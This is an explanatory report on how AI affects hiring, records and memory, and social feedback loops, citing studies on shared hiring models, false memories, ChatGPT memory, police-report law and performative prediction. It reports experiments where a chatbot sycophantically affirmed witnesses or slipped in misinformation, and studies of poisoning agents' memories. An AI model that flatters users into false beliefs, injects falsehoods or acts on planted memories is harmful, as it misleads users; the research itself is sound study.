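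The results were more mixed when the simulation let firms compete for staff. When all firms shared a single model, the applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better, because anyone with one offer tended to have several. But this market was the worst of the AI-based ones at matching the best applicants with jobs. The market that did this best used recent models from five companies. These models shared more errors than randomly chosen models did, but they were also more accurate, so an employer should not choose a worse model just to differ from other employers.

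### Models that favour AI-written text

Applicants also use AI, which creates a bias that ordinary fairness checks miss. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common, had several language models produce their own versions, and then used the same models as evaluators. Most models strongly favoured their own versions over the human ones, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% for the major models after the researchers controlled for quality.

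Xu, Li and Jiang then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Models favoured their own text less consistently when they compared it with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. The disadvantage therefore seems to fall mainly on people who don't use AI.

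Quality is hard to hold constant, since a rewritten résumé may explain the same experience more clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Employers can reduce the bias fairly easily. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing, cut the bias by 17% to 63%.

### Standard scoring and independent assessors

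Standard scoring has advantages over leaving each decision to a different manager. It can treat similar cases alike, and it makes discrimination easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when one algorithm determines who gets hired, investigators can test it directly. When many firms each use their own method, the outcome depends on all the methods and on the order in which the firms hire. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim, Garg and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied what happens when several firms share one.

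Human assessors are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents. Ten managers with the same prejudice will often reject the same applicant, so the one-in-ten-million figure is far too optimistic for people as well as for models. Correcting a biased algorithm once changes how it scores every applicant, but an employer would have to retrain each manager separately.

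It is also possible to combine standard scoring with independent judgement. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan compared three arrangements:

- All firms use the same single estimate of each candidate.
- Each firm makes its own independent estimate.
- All firms use the average of those independent estimates.

The shared average found the best candidates, followed closely by the separate estimates, and the single estimate did worst. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. If each estimate has a typical error of 0.5, the average of ten has one of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. The advantage shrinks when errors are correlated. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that firms would pay to collect so much separate information about everyone.

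Assessors who look at different evidence are likely to be more independent than those who reread the same file. For instance, an employer could have one assessor verify an applicant's work history and another mark a sample of her work without seeing her résumé. You et al. similarly distinguish AI judges that carry out separate checks from those that merely repeat an overall score.

Averaging does not solve what Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most serious problem, that a shared system may stop learning. If it gives a low score to an unfamiliar kind of applicant, nobody hires such people, and the system never gets data on how they would have performed. In simulations where people repeatedly chose between two options, separate groups that did not share information were more likely, taken together, to identify the better one. An algorithm can instead raise the scores of applicants whose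 quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study using a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which this approach selected a more diverse group than ranking by estimated quality. But an employer has to take a chance on uncertain applicants now, while much of what it learns may benefit other firms.

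## Memory: AI in recall, records and archives

Institutions judge people partly from records such as case files and patient notes, and AI systems now write, summarize and search many of these records. AI can also change what people remember. A mistake in a record or a memory can do harm for much longer than a wrong answer in a chat, because people tend to consult records when they have no other way to find out what happened.

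### The memory cycle

A record goes through four stages, each with its own typical failure. The examples in the table come from the fictional water agency.

| Stage | What happens | Typical failure | At the water agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A person or system turns an event into a record | Invention or omission | A case file blames frost for a leak, though the crew never established a cause |
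| Managing | A system sorts, merges, summarises and updates records | Lossy compression, where a shorter version drops details that nobody can recover from it | Five complaints about brown water become "water quality issues" |
| Retrieving | A system finds records and often writes an answer from them | Selective retrieval | A search for "leak" misses the one file that calls it "seepage" |
| Deleting | Someone removes a record, or nobody does | Loss or indefinite retention | The agency deletes the crew's photos after 90 days but keeps a resident's angry phone call for good |

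The stages form a cycle because people often put what they retrieve into new records.

Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system writes down 95% of the important details, keeps 90% of those through later summaries and finds 90% of what is left when someone asks. That person gets about 77% of the details (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). Paper files lose details in the same way, and a clerk taking notes by hand probably misses more than 5% at the first stage. An AI system can therefore leave an institution with better records even though it adds errors of its own.

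### False memories from chatbots

A *false memory* is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Psychologists produced false memories in experiments long before generative AI, usually by showing people an event and later mentioning a wrong detail about it. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* describes a prominent explanation, the source monitoring framework. In this framework, people store a memory along with clues about its source, such as when and how they learned it. If the clues are weak, people can mistake something they heard afterwards for something they saw.

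Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot can give witnesses false memories. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, on a form or from one of two chatbots. One misleading question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

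The first chatbot only read out the questions. The second used a language model that the researchers instructed to agree with whatever people answered. If someone said there was a security camera where the car stopped, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later remembered.

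| | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions beforehand | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

In the immediate test, the scripted chatbot did not produce measurably more false memories than the form. The extra false memories therefore seem to come from the second chatbot's agreement and elaboration rather than from the chat format, so the result is partly about sycophancy. A police officer who agreed with every answer a witness gave might cause as many false memories, but the experiment did not test this.

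The gap in false memories between the chatbot group and the control group also narrowed over a week, from about 26 percentage points to 16, because people in the control group made more mistakes as their memories faded. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

Deliberate deception can also distort memories of text. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article on Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in half of these groups the AI mixed in false points. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the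 misleading summary had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the summary. People who talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their memories than the other groups that used AI, so the chatbot may have confused some of them more than it convinced them.

### Edited photos

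Phones can now remove strangers from a photo or combine the best faces from several shots. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested how such changes affect people's memory of the original. They gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photos, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed each person one of four versions of the set. In the edited versions, AI had changed 12 of the photos, for example by adding a military vehicle or restoring melted ice. Participants then answered questions about the originals.

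| Second set of pictures | Wrong answers about the 12 photos |
|---|---|
| The same photos | 18.9% |
| AI videos made from the same photos | 23.7% |
| AI-edited photos | 31.4% |
| AI videos made from the edited photos | 38.7% |

The first two figures are too close to show a difference, so there is no clear evidence that animating a photo distorts memory if its content stays the same. The edits did distort memory, even though the researchers had labelled the second set "AI-enhanced". However, people saw each original for only about five seconds, and the photos showed strangers, whereas people would presumably have better memories of events in their own lives, such as their weddings.

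Earlier experiments with hand-doctored photos found similar effects. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which doctored photos had a small but consistent effect on what people believed about past events. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention a study with a stronger effect, in which half the participants developed complete or partial false memories after three interviews involving a fake childhood photo and guided imagery. AI's main effect may be to automate such editing, so that someone ends up with an altered picture of their own past without anyone intending to deceive them.

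Overlapping teams of MIT Media Lab researchers and the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus ran the two chatbot experiments and the photo experiment, none of which had more than about 50 people per group. Replications by other researchers would make the size of the effects more certain.

### A chatbot that helps witnesses remember

A chatbot that only asks neutral questions can improve memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 people an event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered brief questions from a chatbot, a third answered an interviewer's questions in person, and a third did neither. A week later, everyone had a detailed interview with a person.

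| First account | Correct details a week later, out of 111 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 89% |
| In person | 52.5 | 90% |
| None | 38.2 | 85% |

The benefit comes from recalling the event early, while the memory is still unstable, so an interviewer taking notes could provide it too. The chatbot is useful when the police can't interview everyone soon enough, for example when there are forty witnesses and two officers. Unlike the chatbot that Chan and colleagues tested, it collects answers without commenting on them.

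### Forgetting which ideas came from AI

People who write with AI often forget who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later, participants had to identify the source of each idea and sentence.

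Participants identified sources most accurately when they had done everything themselves and least accurately when the work was mixed. Compared with wholly human work, the odds of correctly identifying the source of the idea were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence.

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 95% fall in the odds means a fall in accuracy of less than 95%. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is right about their own work 90% of the time, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Reducing those odds by 95% gives 0.45 to 1, or about 31% correct, and reducing them by 86% gives about 56% correct.

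Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. This is a problem for any rule that relies on people to declare their use of AI afterwards. Zindulka and colleagues point out that a court may ask a lawyer, months after a document was filed, which parts of it AI wrote. The lawyer could give a wrong answer in good faith.

### What an AI assistant remembers

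Chatbots originally started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory in April 2024, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it has changed since. At first, ChatGPT saved short notes during a conversation, mostly when the user asked it to. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and selects what to remember. In June 2026, it began releasing a new system built entirely on this process.

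The new system also rewrites its memories as time passes. A note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went to Singapore in July 2026. This prevents ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in the wrong country, but it could create a false record if the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's memory scores on OpenAI's tests rose between 2025 and 2026, from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over long periods, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The new system still fails about one in six of the recall tests and about a quarter of the long-term ones. OpenAI designed these tests, and everyday conversations may be easier or harder.

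Some users would prefer a cruder system that keeps their exact words. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a way to pin memories so that ChatGPT can't rewrite or merge them. Replacing "never suggest recipes with peanuts" with "prefers to avoid nuts", for example, would be a serious loss for the person who gave that instruction.

False entries in an AI system's memory can change what it does later. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) planted false information in the memories of AI agents and then gave them multiple-choice questions. The questions stayed the same, but 82 of 1,064 answers changed. Phi3-14b, a small model, changed about a third of its answers on cybersecurity, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none on cybersecurity and hardly any on other topics.

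An agent can also pick up falsehoods without anyone tampering with its memory directly. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studies agents that keep a memory and take part in online communities, where they can store what they read without reliably recording its source. The paper compares this to the *sleeper effect*, in which people forget that a claim came from an untrustworthy source but the claim still influences them.

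### Deleting a memory

Deleting a fact from an AI system's memory can be hard because the fact may be stored in several places. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a fact may have to remove it from the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that it also does not delete a file the user saved separately. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the source.

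OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Users can avoid some of this retention by starting a temporary chat, which does not add to memory unless they later save it as a regular chat.

Users cannot rely on ChatGPT's memory summary to find everything they need to delete. OpenAI states that the summary can leave out details ChatGPT may use, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that influenced the reply. A user can therefore correct every error listed there and still get answers based on an error that the summary left out.

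### The company remembers and the user forgets

Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that stored memory gives companies power over their users. They define *memory power asymmetry* as an imbalance in which one side of a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history much better than the other, and can use that history selectively. This differs from ordinary worries about privacy because the user was present for everything the company has stored, and the company's advantage is that it can still look up what happened.

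Dorri and Zwick give the example of a customer who disputes a decision such as a refused loan. The provider quotes from archived conversations, but the customer has no comparable record. In another example, a financial adviser chatbot reminds a user that they regretted their impulsive purchases last January. The reminder may well help, but it makes the chatbot the authority on what the user said and felt.

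Dorri and Zwick also defend forgetting. Friends and relatives forget most of each other's embarrassments and small offences, which makes it easier to forgive people and let them change. An assistant might instead keep what someone wrote about their sister after an argument, and three years later still treat the two as estranged.

The theory is plausible but untested, and it fits current products imperfectly. ChatGPT users can reread their old chats, so they are less helpless than the loan customer. Judging by OpenAI's scores, the company's memory is also less accurate than the theory suggests. These errors could make the imbalance worse, since a user who has forgotten a conversation is less likely to notice that the assistant has it wrong. Dorri and Zwick acknowledge that the effects should be weaker where people can see and delete what a system stores, and that some users will welcome the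 help.

Proposed remedies include systems that forget by default, equal access to records, and limits on using information from one part of life in another. OpenAI already offers a version of the last, a setting that confines memories to a single project. But users have to know about the setting and choose it, whereas human forgetting is automatic.

### Why errors in official records last

An AI note-taker in a clinic records the consultation, transcribes it and summarizes the transcript in a note, which the doctor approves. This saves typing and lets the doctor look at the patient. The same process can produce meeting minutes. Summarizing is risky because it tends to remove doubts and qualifications.

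Suppose a patient mentions that she once got a rash after taking penicillin, but that her doctor at the time thought the rash was measles. The note reads "allergic to penicillin". Her current doctor is busy and approves the note, and the clinic deletes the audio. The hospital copies the allergy into its own file, and an insurer copies it from the hospital.

A year later, another doctor finds three files that agree. All three come from one sentence in one note, though they look like separate pieces of evidence. Correcting the clinic's file won't correct the others. The patient can object, but her only evidence against three official documents is her memory of a conversation. Her first doctor is unlikely to remember the conversation, and may have reread the note since.

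Doctors and clerks made such mistakes before AI. An AI note-taker changes the situation partly because its notes are fluent and look complete, which makes a missing qualification harder to notice. But it also makes a recording as it works, and if the clinic kept that recording, an AI-written note would be easier to check than a handwritten one.

The people who attended a meeting usually approve its minutes afterwards, which is a traditional safeguard. But they may read the AI's draft before trying to recall the discussion themselves. If the draft records a tentative suggestion as a decision, some of them may come to remember it as one. The experiments on false memories make this plausible, though none of them tested minutes.

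Storing sensitive conversations in an assistant's general memory also complicates privacy protection. The new memory system in ChatGPT for Healthcare is off by default. OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected patient information while using it, because their health privacy agreement with OpenAI does not cover the feature.

### How often AI drafts contain inventions

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) gives one measure of how often AI drafts depart from their sources. In the system it describes, one AI agent writes a document, a second checks its claims against all the source material, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Across 474 small writing tasks, the second agent detected fabrication in 52% of the drafts it reviewed. The writing agent then revised its work, and successful projects needed 4.3 rounds on average.

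This rate should not be applied to clinics or police stations. The tasks were different, all the agents used models from one family, and the checker was an AI that could have been too strict or too lenient. Waites also presents the results as observations from a working system, not a controlled experiment.

The study is more useful as an argument for keeping sources. The second agent could reject a fabrication only because it had the originals to compare with the draft. Completed projects cost an average of 29 cents each, so this kind of checking is cheap enough for many official records. But neither a person nor an AI can do it once an institution has deleted the recording.

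### California's law on police reports

Police departments have started to use software that drafts reports from body-camera footage. Officers then edit and sign the drafts. A mistake left in the report can affect whether prosecutors charge someone. In the California State Senate's announcement of a bill on the subject, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warns that police accounts too often "become the default truth".

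The bill, SB 524, became law and took effect in January 2026. It has four main requirements:

- The report must identify every AI program used and state that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer who prepared the report must verify its contents and sign it.
- The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- An audit trail must identify who used the AI and which video or audio the report relied on.

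The first draft matters because the finished report may not show which parts the officer wrote and which the software wrote. EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that the software is deliberately built to obscure this, which makes it hard to tell whether an officer is lying about who wrote a passage. The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues suggests that even an honest officer might not know. If the first draft is kept, a defence lawyer can compare it with the signed report and see exactly what the officer changed.

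Under amendments described by the California Legislature, a draft does not count as the officer's official statement. This should let officers correct the software's mistakes without appearing to change their story.

The law still leaves gaps. An earlier version, which LegiPlex summarises, would have made departments keep every draft. The final version makes them keep only the first, which Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". If an officer types a rough account and the software rewrites it, it is debatable whether a first draft exists. Comparing two texts also can't show whether either is true. Someone has to watch the footage to check, and an audit trail that identifies the footage is useful only while the department still has the recording.

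The law also cannot undo any effect the draft has on the officer's memory. An officer who reads an AI-written account an hour after an arrest is in much the same position as the participants who saw edited photos soon after the originals. Having officers record their own recollections before they read the draft would reduce this risk, and results from Dando and Adam suggest it might also help them remember more.

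### AI and the historical record

Societies remember through archives, newspapers and museums as well as through people. An essay in the futures magazine FARSIGHT uses the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's term *tertiary retention* for the memory that people preserve collectively in tools, texts and media. The essay adds that the tools affect what people record, for instance when someone takes a photo in a way that helps software recognise and sort it.

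AI can make neglected archives usable. Libraries hold handwritten letters, court registers and recorded interviews that few people will ever have time to go through, and software can transcribe them well enough for people to search for a name. The FARSIGHT essay describes how Galaxy Zoo, an astronomy project, divides work between people and AI. Volunteers classified pictures of galaxies, and since 2023 an AI system trained on their work has sorted the easy ones and left the strange ones to people. An archive could do the same with old handwriting. A bad transcription does little harm as long as it links to the original page.

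AI systems also produce material that looks historical but isn't. People chat with imitations of historical figures and animate photographs of dead relatives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry that edited pictures of a protest could change how large or angry it seems, and eventually how even the people who were there remember it. Their experiment makes this conceivable, but it tested individuals over a few minutes, not a society over decades. Widely photographed events are also harder to falsify than, say, a 1952 village festival with two surviving photographs, because many people hold copies that contradict the fake.

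Services such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save dated copies of web pages, which let readers see what a news site published before it changed or removed an article. Some publishers have begun to block these services because AI companies could take articles from the archived copies. Publishers have a reasonable interest in being paid for their work, but if a newspaper holds the only copies of its old articles, it can alter them without anyone being able to prove it.

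Wikipedia allows copying but has trouble keeping its readers. It relies on volunteers, who generally start out as readers. If AI Overviews reduce visits to Wikipedia, as they do for outside sites in general, fewer people may volunteer to find and fix its mistakes. Wikipedia also publishes the history of every article, so anyone can see who changed a sentence and when. An AI answer based on an article comes without that record of changes and disputes.

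### The past's hold on the present

Most scholars of memory who write about AI worry that machines, or the people who control them, will change how a society sees its past. Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, has nearly the opposite concern, that AI gives the past too much power over the present. His argument has three steps:

1. Data are traces of things that have already happened, so a model's training data are what remains of a certain past.
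2. Training combines these traces into a single system.
3. The system then acts, for example by answering a question or identifying a tumour, and its ability to do so comes from those traces.

Öhman concludes that every use of such AI is an act of memory. When a model edits a student's essay, many earlier writers in effect influence how the student writes.

Öhman's main example is the law. He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared judges to authors who each add a chapter to the same novel. A judge has to respect the earlier chapters but is free to take the story somewhere new. Öhman argues that as courts come to depend on AI, the balance between generations shifts towards the dead, and that this would be an ethical problem even if the decisions were no less just.

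The argument is right that a model differs from an archive. Old judgments stay in an archive until someone decides to consult them, but a model trained on them applies their patterns to new cases without anyone deciding that those patterns should still be followed. An employer that trains a hiring model on its past hiring decisions has the same problem on a smaller scale.

But Öhman may underestimate how much the living still control. Companies choose the training data and then train their models further to respond in particular ways, so a model can be less tied to old attitudes than the texts it learned from. A judge can also ask a model for the best argument against a precedent. Courts were following precedent long before AI, partly because people need to know in advance what the law will require. Öhman's concern applies most strongly where officials accept a model's answer by default,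 because nobody then chooses whether to continue the story or change it.

### Provenance and keeping originals

A record's *provenance* is where it came from and what has happened to it since. One way to document it is the C2PA standard, which camera makers and software companies developed together. It attaches a cryptographically signed history to the file, which can show which device took a picture and which program edited it. If someone alters the picture without updating the history, the signature no longer matches.

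Such a history is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot, so its absence proves nothing. Even an intact history can't show that a picture's caption is true. When an archive signs its scan of older material, such as a 1930 photograph, the signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the scan, but not that the photograph was genuine.

For text, the equivalent is to log AI contributions as they happen. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a tool that records a writer's prompts and what the AI added. Such a log is more reliable than asking people later, because they remember these details badly. But an employer could also use it to read a writer's discarded drafts and embarrassing questions, which some writers would reasonably resent.

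Keeping the original is a stronger safeguard than either, because it lets people check a record's content as well as its history. But it conflicts with the case for forgetting. A recording of a consultation contains far more than the note, including remarks the doctor rightly left out, so the theft of archived recordings would be worse than the theft of archived notes.

California's rule offers a partial model because it requires the draft to be kept as long as the report, instead of for a fixed number of days. An institution could likewise keep each recording as long as the record made from it, but lock the recording so that staff could open it only if someone disputed the record. For the water agency's photos of broken pipes, this would cost little more than storage. A clinic might prefer to give patients a few months to read their notes and object, and then delete the audio, though it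 could then no longer check an error discovered years later.

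## Feedback loops among perception, evaluation and memory

An institution's records influence where it looks next, and it adds what it finds there to the records. Memory, evaluation and perception therefore form a feedback loop, in which an old error can keep producing new evidence that supports it.

### Inspecting where the faults were

Suppose the water agency inspects pipes in two districts, North and South. The pipes are equally sound, and 10% of inspections in either district find a fault. But crews have inspected North 120 times and South 80 times, so the files show 12 faults in North and 8 in South. The repair system now has to divide 100 new inspections between the districts. The table gives the expected results of three rules.

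| Rule | Inspections, North / South | New faults | Faults on record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share inspections by recorded faults | 60 / 40 | 6 / 4 | 18 / 12 |
| Send every crew to the district with more recorded faults | 100 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 22 / 8 |
| Share inspections by faults per inspection | 50 / 50 | 5 / 5 | 17 / 13 |

Under the first rule, the false 60:40 split persists. A manager who checked the forecast would find 60% of the new faults in North, as predicted. Sending every crew to North makes the error worse, raising North's share of recorded faults to 73%. Dividing faults by inspections removes the error, because 12 out of 120 and 8 out of 80 are both 10%.

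If crews had instead visited each district 100 times, the difference between 12 and 8 faults would be due to chance, and dividing faults by visits would give misleading rates of 12% and 8%. New inspections would gradually correct these rates, provided that crews kept visiting both districts.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the same problem in software that sends police to areas with the most recorded crime. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with a probability proportional to its recorded crimes, and any crime the officer finds is added to the record. If the true crime rates are equal, each area's long-run share of visits is random, with probabilities that depend only on the starting counts, so police cannot learn from the records that the rates are equal, however much data they collect. If the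 areas start with 12 and 8 recorded crimes, the first gets 60% of visits on average, but there is about an 18% chance that the second gets more visits in the long run.

Small real differences between areas have disproportionately large effects. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every visit, although its fair share is 52%.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can report a crime no matter where the officer is. Under the paper's formula, if these reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the 11% area gets about 54% of visits instead of all of them. A complaints line should therefore protect the water agency fairly well, as long as residents of both districts are equally ready to complain.

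### Predictions that change what they predict

The agency's forecast changes only the records, because inspecting a pipe doesn't make it leak. Other forecasts change the event they predict. If a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the extra cost makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when it changes the thing it predicts, and so the data the predictor later learns from.

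They measure a model's error on the data that result from using it, which they call its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for one case and its outcome, ℓ for the error on that case, and E for the average. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when the institution uses the model. In ordinary machine learning, the model's predictions don't affect this distribution.

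A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for loans. In a hypothetical example, a bank scores two equally large groups of borrowers. If the scores had no effect, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. But for every percentage point a score is above or below 50%, actual repayment rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

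The bank first predicts that 70% of the safer group will repay. The good score brings cheaper loans, and 75% repay. The bank retrains, predicts 75%, and 76.25% repay. With further rounds, the rate approaches 76.7%, while the riskier group's repayment rate falls to 23.3%. At these rates the model is stable because its predictions match the results. The optimal model, which is optimal only in having the lowest prediction error, predicts 90% and 10%, and the results are 80% and 20%. Its predictions are ten points off, but its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179) because it makes people's behaviour more predictable. The riskier borrowers are worse off under the optimal model than under the stable one.

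Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

In this condition, ε is how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the average error rises as the settings move away from their best values, and β is how quickly the slope of the error changes with the data or the settings. The condition requires that people not react too strongly to the model, because otherwise retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app that predicts a clear road can fill it with cars, then predict a jam and empty it again.

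The same paper proves that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models have similar settings. But similar settings can still give very different results. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where retraining converges on a stable model with the highest possible performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, no matter how predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The water agency's 60:40 forecast of recorded faults is an example, since it keeps coming true and keeps sending crews to the wrong places.

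### Bias that grows between people and models

People can learn a bias from a model that learned it from other people. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this with sets of happy and sad faces in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Half the sets were sad, but the first group of 50 people called 53% of all the sets sad. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

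A new group then worked with this network. The share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's answers rose from 50% at the start to 61% in the last block of trials. When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the data contain little else to learn from, a model can reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it classified every set as sad. When they trained it on nearly accurate answers with the same slight bias, it did not exaggerate the bias. Cleaner training data can therefore prevent amplification even if some bias remains.

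People who believed the network was a person drifted less, to only 55%. In a separate task with moving dots, people became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm and more biased after working with a biased one. The two algorithms influenced them equally, but they thought the biased one had influenced them less.

The experiment followed the bias from people to a model and on to other people, but did not retrain the model on the last group's answers. It is therefore unknown whether the bias would keep growing over further rounds. Participants also saw each set of faces for only half a second, and people may be harder to influence when they can look for longer or find out the right answer.

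### Narrower language and locked-in beliefs

People seem to be picking up language from chatbots. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a study of 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. Speakers began to use more of the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous", even on religious podcasts. Hiromu Yakura, one of the researchers, worries that language could become less diverse, which would also make the training data for later models less diverse. But using these words more often doesn't mean that the speakers' ideas have changed.

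*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies whether beliefs could narrow in the same way. *Lock-in* means that a belief becomes dominant and practically irreversible. In the paper's model, a single AI system learns from all its users' beliefs and reports a combined belief back to them. Each person treats this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinion. Counting that opinion twice makes them more confident, the system learns from the more confident belief, and the cycle repeats.

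With N participants including the AI, lock-in to a false belief is certain if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and one AI, lock-in follows if both values are above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth, because they also keep making observations of their own.

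If trust stayed fixed, having millions of users would make the threshold easier to cross, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may fall as a group grows. If the AI's trust in each person were 1/(N − 1), the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also doesn't determine how false the final belief is, so the belief could be only slightly wrong.

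Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small GPT model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their views, and their views converged near one extreme on all four topics. However, they received no new evidence, and the same model was used for both the people and the authority.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of ChatGPT conversations involving about 167,000 people and measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. The researchers do not know what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary.

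Lock-in also doesn't require a model to keep learning from its users. In the experiment on X, people who switched the algorithm on began to follow new accounts, whose posts they would still see after switching it off.

### Economic models of knowledge collapse

A society could also lose knowledge because people stop producing it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People usually learn both together. A programmer who fixes an unusual bug may post an explanation that helps others. If an AI agent fixes the bug, the programmer still benefits, but nobody writes the explanation.

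In the model, the stock of general knowledge, X, changes as follows:

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E))

E is what people add by learning, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. When Σ² is 0.1, a stock of general knowledge that starts at 5 stays there if people add 5 in each period. If AI advice halves what they add, the stock falls towards 3.9. It may then fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own cases and so make less effort. If the AI is accurate enough and effort is responsive enough, the stock shrinks towards zero. Advice about particular cases then becomes useless too, because in this model it has no value without general knowledge.

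The model predicts collapse only under the strong assumption that people cut their effort by more than 4% when the reward for learning falls by 1%. The basic version also assumes that AI generates no general knowledge itself, which doesn't fit fields such as protein design, where AI already helps scientists make discoveries. In a version where AI does generate some, the stock of general knowledge can still fall, but not to zero. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises social media posts that presented the model as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge, but describes the model as useful for showing a slow loss that short-term productivity figures would miss.

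Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell as people turned to AI. The decline supports the argument's first step, that people contribute less, but doesn't show that programmers collectively know less.

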